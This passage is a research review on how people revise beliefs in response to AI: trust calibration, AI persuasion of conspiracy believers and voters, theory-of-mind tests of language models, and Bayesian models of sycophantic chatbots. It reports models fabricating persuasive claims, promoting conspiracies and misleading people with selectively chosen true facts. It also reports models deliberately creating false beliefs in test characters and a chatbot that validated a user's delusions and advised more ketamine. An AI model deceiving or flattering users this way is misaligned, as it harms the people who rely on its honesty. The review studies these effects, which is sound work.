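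A Bayesian with a very firm opinion (a large $S$) would also barely change it, so people who never changed a rating in all 30 trials may have held firm opinions. If so, it wasn't because their opinions were accurate. At the end of a task, they were wrong about the AI's accuracy by 30 points on average, compared with 21 points for everyone else, and the feedback had been equally surprising for both groups.

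### The order of the evidence

The benchmark uses only the totals $c$ and $f$, so the order of the answers doesn't affect its result, though it may affect what people believe. Biswas and colleagues connect their work to the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992 to explain order effects. The simplest version of that model is the drifting number described earlier, which moves towards 100% after good news and towards 0% after bad news.

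Suppose a person's opinion starts at 50%, and each item of news moves it half of the remaining distance towards 100% or 0%. Good news followed by bad news takes it to 75% and then to 37.5%. The opposite order takes it to 25% and then to 62.5%, so the last item has the greater influence. The second stage of the gate has the same form, but the gate adds a chance that an item leaves the opinion unchanged.

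It is unclear from these data how much order matters when people deal with AI. People changed their ratings on about 37% of the first three trials in a task and on about 29–33% of the later ones. This could mean that early impressions last, or that people got tired of moving a slider.

A Bayesian could show either pattern. If she thinks the AI's accuracy may change over time, as it does when a developer updates the product, she should give recent answers more weight. If she thinks the accuracy is fixed, she should change her rating less as the trials go on, because each new answer is a smaller share of the evidence.

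### Learning a system's bias

People can also learn steadily from an AI and judge worse as a result. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the set looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad than happy, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified sets as sad 65% of the time.

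Another 50 people then did the task alongside the network. For each set, they gave their own answer, then saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Before working with the network, they said "sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 trials with it, 56.3% of their first answers were "sad", rising to 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer to the same set, so they must have picked up the tendency from its earlier answers.

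The network magnified the bias. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", it output "sad" every time, because always guessing the most common label is the best strategy when the labels are random. The people adopted only part of the network's bias, but they still became more biased than the group whose answers had trained it.

A comparison group who saw other people's answers showed no significant change. To test whether the answers or their source caused the difference, Glickman and Sharot switched the labels. The network's answers raised "sad" responses by 6.4 points when participants knew they came from an AI, and by 3.9 points when participants thought they came from a person. Human answers labelled as an AI's raised "sad" responses by 2.5 points.

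Two further experiments found the same kind of learning in other tasks. In one, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points raised their estimates by about 2 points, while an accurate algorithm reduced their errors. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the researchers measured equal influence from both.

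In the other, 100 people chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time at first, and 38% of the time after looking at pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. All of these changes were measured during the experiments, so nobody knows whether they last.

Glickman and Sharot say that people who think an AI is better than humans at a task may be rational to learn from it. Random mistakes would cancel out over 300 answers, but a consistent bias doesn't, so the assumption that the person has a correct model of the AI fails here. A Bayesian who allowed for a consistent bias would learn more cautiously, but without seeing the correct answers, she would have trouble telling the AI's bias from her own.

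### Changing minds with facts

An AI that tries to persuade people can change their beliefs more. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo. The AI argued against the theory with some participants and discussed an unrelated topic with the rest.

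Belief fell 16.8 points further in the first group than in the second, and a larger repeat of the experiment found a difference of 12.3 points. These figures predate September 2026, when the researchers corrected the study's data archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The main analyses now include 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still show a reduction in belief of about 20%. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a news summary of the study, reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

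The effect could have come from the facts, from the friendly conversation or from trust in a machine. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time. Among 1,290 people, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without using facts or reasoning, the drop was only 3.8 points. The drop did not detectably change when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or roughly halved the length of the AI's replies. But each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so a warning might still have a moderate effect.

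The researchers also checked whether their method of measuring belief had produced the result. Writing out one's reasons might itself raise doubts, so one group rated their belief before doing so. People might also have been conceding only their particular reasons, so another group rated a statement that left those reasons out. Belief fell by about as much in both groups.

Facts caused most of the change in belief, as a Bayesian account predicts. This counts against the view that conspiracy believers are immune to evidence. People who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more, as Bayesians would. But the average change was modest, from 80.5% to 69.6%, which reduces the odds from 4.1 to 2.3. The AI made about 26 factual claims per conversation, so if all the claims had counted equally and independently, each would have shifted the odds by only about 2%. A Bayesian might react this weakly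 if she thought the AI was presenting only the facts that supported its case. But then a warning that the AI was trying to persuade her should have weakened the effect, unless she had assumed this from the start.

### Persuasion without accuracy

Much larger experiments on political opinions also suggest that people are persuaded by facts, or at least by claims that sound like facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 issues in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people's agreement by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

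Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

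*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes, moved opinions by 8.3 points. AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

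Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims they made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did ($R^2 = 0.89$ versus 0.75). People's sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate ($r = 0.05$).

If people can't tell true claims from false ones, an AI should be able to promote a conspiracy theory about as well as it can debunk one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans, who each named a theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief in the theory by 12.1 points when it argued against it and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects.

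Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the increase in belief to 4.6 points, while debunking remained about as effective. Some of this reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. In the other conversations, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion, so checking each claim separately would not have protected them.

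These results contradict the assumption that a person knows how likely she would be to hear a claim if it were true and if it were false. A Bayesian who can't check claims but expects most of them to be true would also find a larger number of them more persuasive. That expectation is reasonable until someone tells the AI to mislead her, since about four in five claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate.

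Reported belief was also a poor guide to what people would do. In the last conspiracy experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion willing to share a post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that proportion by at most 9 points, and the increase wasn't statistically significant for any of the four models tested, although three of them had raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Perhaps people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe in private. To predict what people will do, an AI agent would need to model how they act on their beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves.

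### How long the changes last

| | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs, 2024 study | 16.8 points | No significant change after 10 days or 2 months |
| Political opinions, 2025 study (GPT-4o) | About 7 to 10 points | 36–42% of it left after 1 month |
| Political opinions, 2026 study | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The difference may come partly from the subject. Whether a secret plot took place is a question of fact, but agreement with a policy also depends on values and the news. The intervals differ too, and no one has followed the conspiracy believers for ten months. We don't know how long a belief in a conspiracy would last after an AI had promoted it, because Costello and colleagues corrected the AI's false claims before people left the study. In their first experiment, the correction left belief about 6 points lower than at the start.

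Fading is hard to explain with a simple Bayesian model, in which people never forget. Their beliefs could still drift back as they met new evidence, because the conversation would become a smaller share of everything they knew. But if agreement behaves like the probability in the benchmark, and everyone meets the same new evidence, a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 requires new evidence amounting to nearly six times what people had right after the conversation. For most policy issues that seems like a lot to take in within ten months, so forgetting is probably part of the explanation.

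### Letting the AI form the belief

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided what the AI would discuss. In ordinary life, people bring their own questions to a chatbot and may simply adopt its answers. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, call this belief offloading, and distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as saving passwords on a computer. Unlike a stored password, a belief guides what a person goes on to think and do.

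They set three conditions: the person believes something partly because of what the AI said, she reasons from it or acts on it, and it continues to guide her over time. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She keeps shopping there and gradually starts to see herself as part of a "posh" group, although her own values might have led her to the cheaper ALDI.

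This paper is conceptual and has no experiment. Its three conditions identify beliefs that came from an AI, but they are too broad to show which of those beliefs should worry us. With a good teacher in place of the AI, a student who learns something, remembers it and uses it would meet all three. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI generates and frames ideas the person wouldn't have produced alone, but good teachers do that too.

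By Bayesian standards, a person who is sure that an AI has all of her evidence and more, and that its probabilities are well calibrated, should replace her own probability with the AI's. But if she remembers only the AI's answer and one of its reasons later turns out to be false, she has no way of knowing that the answer is affected. A Bayesian who had kept track of the evidence would lower her confidence.

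An experiment on charitable giving by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026 comes closest to testing all three conditions. After talking with either an AI or a professional fundraiser, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision, so people had acted on what the AI told them, but it did not continue to guide them. However, they had spoken to it only once, for about ten minutes. Someone who consults the same chatbot every week would keep hearing its view, and we can learn little from these experiments about how that affects their beliefs.

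## Language models as predictors of human beliefs

In 2023 Klassen and colleagues suggested asking a sufficiently advanced language model what people would believe in a given situation. With such a model, a designer may not have to write rules for predicting beliefs by hand or fit them to recordings.

The household robot could describe its afternoon to a language model and ask where the owner thinks the plates are, which is a question about her current belief. Before leaving a note, the robot could ask the model to predict how the note will change her mind. It could also ask how its own conduct will affect her, for example whether she will stop reading its notes if it leaves ten a day. Current models answer questions about present beliefs well, at least in short stories. They are poor at predicting changes of mind, and researchers have hardly tested whether the models can predict an agent's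 own effect on real people.

### The false-belief test

Psychologists have used the false-belief test on children since the 1980s. A child watches a character put an object somewhere and leave. Someone else moves the object, and the experimenter asks where the character will look for it. A child who names the new place hasn't separated the character's belief from her own.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave tests of this kind to 11 language models. In one type of task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models couldn't repeat answers from their training data. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models or the classic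 tests don't measure it. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) calls this conclusion controversial.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) had already challenged the positive results. Ullman made small changes to the stories that removed the character's false belief, such as making the bag transparent. In many of his examples, GPT-3.5 passed the original test but answered the altered version as if the character could not see the popcorn. A model that had only learned how such stories usually go would make this mistake. In a kitchen with glass cupboard doors, it would predict that the owner was wrong about where her plates were, even though she could see them.

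Models of that period also had trouble tracking their user's beliefs. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) told 15 models "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asked whether the speaker believed it. The answer is always yes, but the models got it right only 54.4% of the time when the statement was false. They got it right 80.7% of the time when the false belief belonged to someone called James or Mary. An assistant with this weakness would be least reliable about its user's false beliefs, which are the ones it most needs to track.

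Newer models largely get the simple stories right. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested models for the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what you know. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where the character had reason to look and about 0% to the one that held the object. The older GPT-4o was erratic, giving the right container an average of 43% in one condition and about 77% in others.

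How the models predict beliefs is less clear. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) traces the computation inside two smaller models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B, and finds components that track whether a representation differs from the present state of the world. The same components respond to an outdated photograph, which involves nobody's perspective. This general ability would be enough to notice that the owner's idea of her cupboards is out of date. But a robot also has to predict whether she will become suspicious when she hears a door, or distrust a note, and this ability would not be enough for that. The paper leaves open whether the models also have mechanisms specifically for beliefs.

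Language models score lower on tests of real people's beliefs than on the stories. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) used GPT-5 to infer which landmarks people had in mind in recorded conversations about maps. GPT-5's answers matched earlier annotations about 81% of the time for listeners and 64% for speakers. Listeners' beliefs are easier to infer because their replies show how they understood what they heard.

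### Using what one knows about a belief

A robot that correctly answers "she thinks they're on the right" may still not leave her a note. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they ignore this possibility. The benchmarks measure *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do or think, but what matters in use is *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Psychologists often need to test only literal theory of mind in people, because a person who can predict a partner's move will normally act on the prediction, but we can't assume that a language model will.

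Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward an agent misses by not responding to its partner in the best way:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's reward in round $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward for the best response. In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always made the same move. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round. LLaMA-2 70B correctly predicted the partner's next move 96.8% of the time but had a regret of 0.97, about the same as random play. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05.

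A later reasoning model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, showed the opposite pattern. It predicted just 64% of its partner's moves, but its regret was only 0.07. Scores on belief questions can therefore underestimate how well a model acts, as well as overestimate it.

Newer models play better than these. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as human players, and in a version of rock, paper, scissors it adapted to increasingly sophisticated opponents better than people did. Several weaker models improved when prompted to predict the opponent's choice first.

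The improvement may not have come from predicting the opponent's choices. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much more with the new prompt, even though its predictions were right less often than chance. Players who switched between options more often also tended to earn more. The opponents were computer programs, so the games show adaptation to an algorithm's choices but provide little evidence about what a person would believe.

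### EnactToM

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test closer to the robot's situation. Two or more AI agents work in a simulated house. Each agent knows things the others don't, can't enter every room and can send only a few messages. To complete a task, they have to get the right information to the right agent in time. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what the others know. They also discard any task that agents fail even when everyone has all the information, so that failures don't simply reflect trouble handling doors and furniture.

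On the hard tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts. The models answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly, but this figure is an average over single attempts, so the two results are not directly comparable. The table gives comparable figures by averaging the seven models' published scores.

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task, average attempt | 19% | 5% |
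| Answered the belief questions, average attempt | 19% | 45% |
| Completed the task in all three attempts | 6% | 0% |
| Answered the belief questions in all three attempts | 6% | 16% |

On the hard tasks the gap remains large. On the standard tasks it disappears on average, and both Gemini models completed more tasks than they answered questions about. (Three models had some missing runs, which count as failures, but leaving those models out gives the same picture.)

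Much of the difference probably comes from how Juneja and colleagues made the hard tasks. A program wrote new tasks after studying examples. For the hard tasks, 90% of the examples came from tasks that a group of three leading models, including two of the seven tested, had failed to complete. For the standard tasks, the figure was 80%. The hard tasks therefore contain more of whatever makes acting difficult, but their belief questions aren't necessarily harder. The results show that a model can know what its partners believe and still fail to use that knowledge, but they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary work.

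Juneja and colleagues read 40 of the failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the team needed but sent the cabinet's number only after the others had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. In another, an agent opened a fridge as planned but never told the teammates who needed to know. The household robot makes the same mistake when it moves the plates and leaves no note.

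### Forecasting the effect of a message

To decide whether a note is worth leaving, the robot has to predict what the owner will believe after reading it. Several studies have compared such predictions with what people reported believing, and most results are discouraging.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used an online forum where people post an opinion and later confirm whether a reply changed it. Language models judged whether each reply would be persuasive. Their agreement with the original posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both the models and the posters said "changed" half the time, they would have agreed on 54% to 59% of replies. This doesn't show that models are worse than people at this task, because another person might also struggle to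 guess what would persuade a stranger.

Knowing more about a person can improve a model's predictions, but *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that models struggled even when given each participant's initial position, personality and background. Participants rated their position on a topic, read three messages and rated it again. Researchers gave the models the same messages and asked them to predict each participant's new rating. The participants themselves moved only slightly, towards more balanced positions.

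Simulated people tend to respond to persuasion more strongly than real people do. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025), messages encouraging environmentally friendly behaviour had almost no effect on real participants but a marked effect on simulated ones. The simulations did reproduce the general direction of people's responses to different persuasion techniques. A designer could perhaps use them to compare two drafts of a note, but shouldn't rely on them to estimate how many owners either draft would convince. Overestimating change is especially risky for an agent meant to keep people informed, because it may conclude that a short note has corrected a reader's false belief when the reader has barely noticed the note.

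Language models seem to simulate people's changing beliefs better when they track those beliefs explicitly. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) recorded how people's beliefs changed over several turns of a conversation. Ordinary language models simulating those people scored 64 for similarity to human behaviour. A simulator that also tracked its current belief, using a Bayesian update after each message, scored 81, about the same as a human reference score of 80. This fits the success of inverse planning, which also represents beliefs explicitly. But a simulator whose beliefs change in a humanlike way can still fail to predict what a particular person will think next.

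### Forecasting the effect of the agent's own conduct

An agent choosing between two actions needs to know what a person will believe if it takes each one. Recordings of past behaviour may not answer this. Jiang and Wang give the example of a negotiator who makes concessions mostly when a deal is already close. In the recordings, agreement often follows a concession, but conceding earlier might not help at all. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026), they write the two questions as

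$$P(Y \mid h, a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y \mid h, \operatorname{do}(a))$$

where $Y$ is the person's response, $h$ is the history so far and $a$ is the action. The expression on the left describes what tends to follow when someone happens to choose $a$. The one on the right describes what would follow if the agent were made to do $a$, which is what it needs for planning.

Jiang and Wang examined 113 works on predicting other agents and looked for experiments in which the system or the experimenter chose the action, a real person responded, and the researchers scored a forecast of that response. Only two works met all three conditions in their main evaluation, and neither used a language model. One predicted what learners would do next in an educational game. The other predicted how far people would trust a robot with new tasks after seeing it succeed or fail at something else, which is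 close to what the household robot needs. Jiang and Wang then checked every experiment in the 25 language-model papers in their sample and found none that met all three conditions.

Most of the other works tested something easier to measure, such as whether a system could identify someone's present state of mind or reach its goal. Reaching a goal is weak evidence of accurate prediction, since a negotiator can get a good deal while misjudging the other side. Better predictions don't guarantee better decisions either. In the educational game, a change that made the predictions more accurate led to a worse choice of teaching actions.

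The sample doesn't cover the whole field, and both qualifying works turned up only in a late, targeted search. The experiment with three messages per participant appears to meet all three conditions, since researchers chose the messages and compared a language model's predictions with real people's answers. But the messages came from strangers on the internet, so the experiment can't show whether a model would predict how people respond to its own words when they know an AI wrote them and may have seen it make mistakes before.

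The best evidence on how an agent's own actions change beliefs comes from simulated characters. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) adapted the false-belief test by telling a model to make a character believe something, rather than asking it what the character believed. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but couldn't persuade them by talking. For example, to make Liam believe that the clock was still in the cupboard, the model could let him see it there, send him out and then move the clock. Some tasks involved beliefs about beliefs, and some combined several goals.

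For each task, Slater and colleagues also asked the model ordinary questions about a story that ended with the same beliefs. The table shows the share of the 440 tasks involving false beliefs that each of four models passed in each form.

| | Answered the questions | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

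The four models score about the same on the questions, but their success in acting varies by more than a factor of two, as Riemer and colleagues would expect. GPT-5 has no such gap between answering and acting. It was the only model to outperform the human participants, though its results varied more across settings than theirs did.

The characters are much easier to manage than people. They notice whatever happens in their room, go wherever the model sends them and never question why. Success therefore shows that a model can plan around beliefs when it knows the exact rules by which they change. Nobody has such rules for real people, and language models' poor forecasts of persuasion suggest that they don't yet provide them.

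### Noticing a misunderstanding and stepping in

An assistant that could notice when two people had misunderstood each other might not need to forecast every change of belief. Zhu and colleagues tried to detect such misunderstandings in recorded conversations where one person guides another along a route and their maps differ slightly. If the guide's map shows two forests and the follower's shows one, they may talk about "the forest" without realising that they mean different places.

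For each mention of a landmark, the system records four things: the landmark the speaker means, the one the listener understands, the one the speaker thinks the listener understands, and the one the listener thinks the speaker means. GPT-5 fills in the beliefs about beliefs. A formula then turns this record into a risk score:

$$F = 0.15\,U + 0.20\,C + 0.30\,H + 0.35\,V$$

$U$ measures how uncertain the listener sounds, $C$ whether either party has openly contradicted or corrected the other, $H$ how likely the difference between the maps is to cause further trouble, and $V$ how far the recorded beliefs conflict. Zhu and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and moderate changes to them didn't alter the main findings.

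The system found 45 of the 69 misunderstandings in the test conversations, or 65%. Without the beliefs about beliefs, it found 26%, all of them by a fallback rule that flags landmarks duplicated on one map. Beliefs about beliefs matter here because two people who each think they agree show few signs of a misunderstanding. However, GPT-5 could use later parts of the conversation, where people sometimes discovered the mistake themselves, and a live assistant wouldn't have those parts.

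Zhu and colleagues then used the risk scores to train a language model to decide when to intervene by asking or checking something. The model saw only one participant's side and a short summary of the beliefs that participant could know about. They scored its decisions by F1, which combines the share of needed interventions it made with the share of its interventions that were needed. Two versions trained with the risk score reached about 0.42, compared with 0.34 for a version trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that teaches a model to prefer the better of two replies.

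The comparison makes the training look more effective than it is. The original model scored 0.41 without training when given the belief summary, and about 0.5 when the prompt included five worked examples. One failed version intervened at every opportunity and got the highest score, 0.60, so F1 is a poor measure of whether people would want the assistant around. The training did give more consistent results than DPO, whose scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.40 over three runs. Removing the belief summary lowered the scores of the untrained model and both risk-trained versions by 0.06 to 0.07, which is modest evidence that stating the beliefs explicitly helps.

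The assistant was tested only on recordings, so nobody heard its questions, and the results can't show whether those questions would have cleared up any confusion. An assistant that interrupts too often may also teach people to ignore it.

### Prediction and deception

Zhu and colleagues warn that the same methods could be used to find differences between people's beliefs and exploit them. For example, if the record shows that a customer has misunderstood a fee, a dishonest assistant could rush the customer into signing instead of explaining the fee.

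Slater and colleagues found that every model was better at producing true beliefs than false ones, as were the human participants. They regard this as a good sign. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success were about a sixth as high when the goal involved a false belief. But the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested, so the finding may become less reassuring as models improve.

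Better prediction may even help a deceptive agent more than an honest one. An agent can often give someone a true belief just by letting them see what happened, but to give them a false one, it has to control what they see and anticipate what they will infer from it. For example, a robot that is unsure what its owner believes can stay honest by leaving her a note after every move, though some of the notes will be unnecessary. To hide a broken plate from her, the robot would need a better estimate of what she knows.

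Slater and colleagues gave the models their goals, so the experiment tests whether a model can create a false belief but doesn't show when it would choose that goal for itself.

A language model that predicts people's beliefs poorly can still be unsafe. In experiments, language models have out-persuaded expert debaters, although they can barely detect whether a given reply changed a given person's mind. A message that works on enough people can mislead many of them even if the agent can't identify which ones.

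## Feedback loops between a chatbot and its user

A chatbot can strengthen a user's false belief by agreeing with it, even if nobody intends this. The tendency to agree with or validate users regardless of the truth is called sycophancy, and it arises partly because RLHF rewards answers that people like. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of medical and mathematical queries. In other tests, when a user stated a wrong answer as an opinion, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average.

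A chatbot that agrees with its user can create a feedback loop. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, the user voices it more confidently, and the chatbot supports it again. Researchers call it delusional spiralling when a long conversation of this kind leaves someone highly confident of an outlandish belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

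Both of these papers, which appeared in February 2026, argue that such cases can arise without bad reasoning, even in someone who follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

### Four steps, repeated a hundred times

Chandra and colleagues imagine a user who wants to know whether something is true, for example whether a vaccine is safe. In their simulations the truth is always $H=1$ (safe), and the falsehood is $H=0$ (dangerous). Each round of conversation has four steps:

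1. The user voices a view, which she picks at random according to her current belief. If she is 30% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 30% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts about the question.
3. The bot picks something to report.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Each fact is either reassuring or alarming. A fact is reassuring with probability 3/5 if the vaccine is safe and 2/5 if it is dangerous. (The paper's own vaccine example labels the evidence the opposite way, which doesn't fit these numbers.) The user starts out 50% sure that the vaccine is safe, and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. A spiral is "catastrophic" if she becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point.

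The bot's sycophancy, $\pi$, is the probability that it replies sycophantically in a given round. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two facts at random. When a fabricating bot replies sycophantically, it always supports the view the user has just voiced, and it invents a fact if neither true one does. A factual bot's sycophantic replies can only use one of the two true facts.

A naive user assumes that the bot is always impartial. To her, each message multiplies the odds by

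$$\frac{3/5}{2/5} = 1.5$$

in one direction or the other. Being 99% sure means odds of 99 to 1. Since $1.5^{11} \approx 86$ and $1.5^{12} \approx 130$, she gets there once she has heard 12 more alarming messages than reassuring ones. With an impartial bot, only 40% of messages are alarming, so this rarely happens. The chance is $(2/3)^{12}$, or about 0.8%, even if the conversation never ends.

Now suppose that the bot is factual but fully sycophantic ($\pi = 1$). When she voices the false view, it can support her unless both facts are reassuring, which gives a probability of $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. When she voices the true view, she hears something alarming only if both facts are alarming, with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If she gives the falsehood a probability of $q$, the overall chance of an alarming message is

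$$0.64\,q + 0.16\,(1-q) = 0.16 + 0.48\,q$$

For an undecided user this probability is 40%, the same as with an impartial bot, so the sycophancy makes no overall difference until she begins to lean one way. The probability passes one half when $q$ is about 0.71. Below that level she drifts on average towards the truth, and above it towards the falsehood. Three more alarming messages than reassuring ones are enough to take her past that level, which can easily happen by chance.

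### Naive and informed users

An informed user knows that the bot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often, a rate written as $\pi$. She starts by treating every value of $\pi$ as equally likely, and estimates $\pi$ and the truth about the vaccine together. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, in steps of 0.1.

| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
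| Fabricating bot | Catastrophic spirals become more common as $\pi$ rises, reaching 50% at $\pi = 1$ | Much rarer; above the impartial bot's rate for $\pi$ from 0.1 to 0.5, with a decline from about 0.6 |
| Factual bot | Rarer than with the fabricating bot, but still more common as $\pi$ rises | Rarer than for the naive user; above the impartial bot's rate from $\pi = 0.2$ upwards |

For a naive user, even $\pi = 0.1$ raised the rate significantly with either kind of bot. The 50% figure arises because a fully sycophantic fabricator passes on no information about the world, so half of its users end up convinced of the truth and half of the falsehood. The first view a user voices strongly influences which of the two they end up believing. It follows from the model's definitions that someone who happens to voice the falsehood first ends up believing it about 74% of the time.

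With the factual bot at $\pi = 1$, the same kind of calculation gives catastrophic spirals in at most about 15% of conversations. Banning fabrication helps a great deal, but the bot can still mislead by choosing which true facts to report. Costello and colleagues saw something similar in real people, whose belief in conspiracy theories rose even when the AI was told to use only accurate information.

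To separate sycophancy from plain inaccuracy, Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that made things up at random, whatever the user thought. It caused fewer spirals in naive users than the sycophantic fabricator at every level above zero. Random falsehoods can also mislead users, but they don't adjust to users' opinions as those opinions change.

An informed user can detect a highly sycophantic bot that fabricates, because it agrees with her even when she switches sides. She then discounts its messages, and her belief stays near 50%. A factual bot was more dangerous than a fabricating one for informed users. Chandra and colleagues suspect that its sycophancy is harder to detect because it sometimes has nothing agreeable to report. They compare this to Bayesian persuasion, in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

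But an informed user can be misled only so often. When someone with a correct model is 99% sure of something, she is wrong at most one time in a hundred, so if she starts at 50%, she can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most 1 conversation in 99. The informed user's model is correct on average over the levels of sycophancy she considers, so this limit applies to her average rate across those levels, and the rate at a particular level can be higher. The limit does not apply to the naive user. The very high rates in the simulations therefore come from the human's false model of the agent, and correcting that model removes most of the danger. Chandra and colleagues argue that small rates still matter when a billion people use chatbots, and recommend reducing sycophancy itself.

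### Surer, but no closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths reach their conclusion by a proof instead of a simulation. Their user voices a hypothesis $h^*$, picked at random according to her current belief $p(h)$. The bot then makes up an example $d$ of the kind that $h^*$ would predict. She mistakes it for independent evidence and updates. Averaged over everything that could happen, her new belief in any hypothesis $h$ is

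$$\mathbb{E}[p(h \mid d)] = \sum_d p(d)\,\frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(d)} = p(h), \quad \text{where } p(d) = \sum_{h^*} p(d \mid h^*)\,p(h^*)$$

The first $p(d)$ is how often the bot produces an example, and the $p(d)$ in the denominator is how often she expects to see it. The two are equal, and so cancel, because the bot takes its hypotheses from her.

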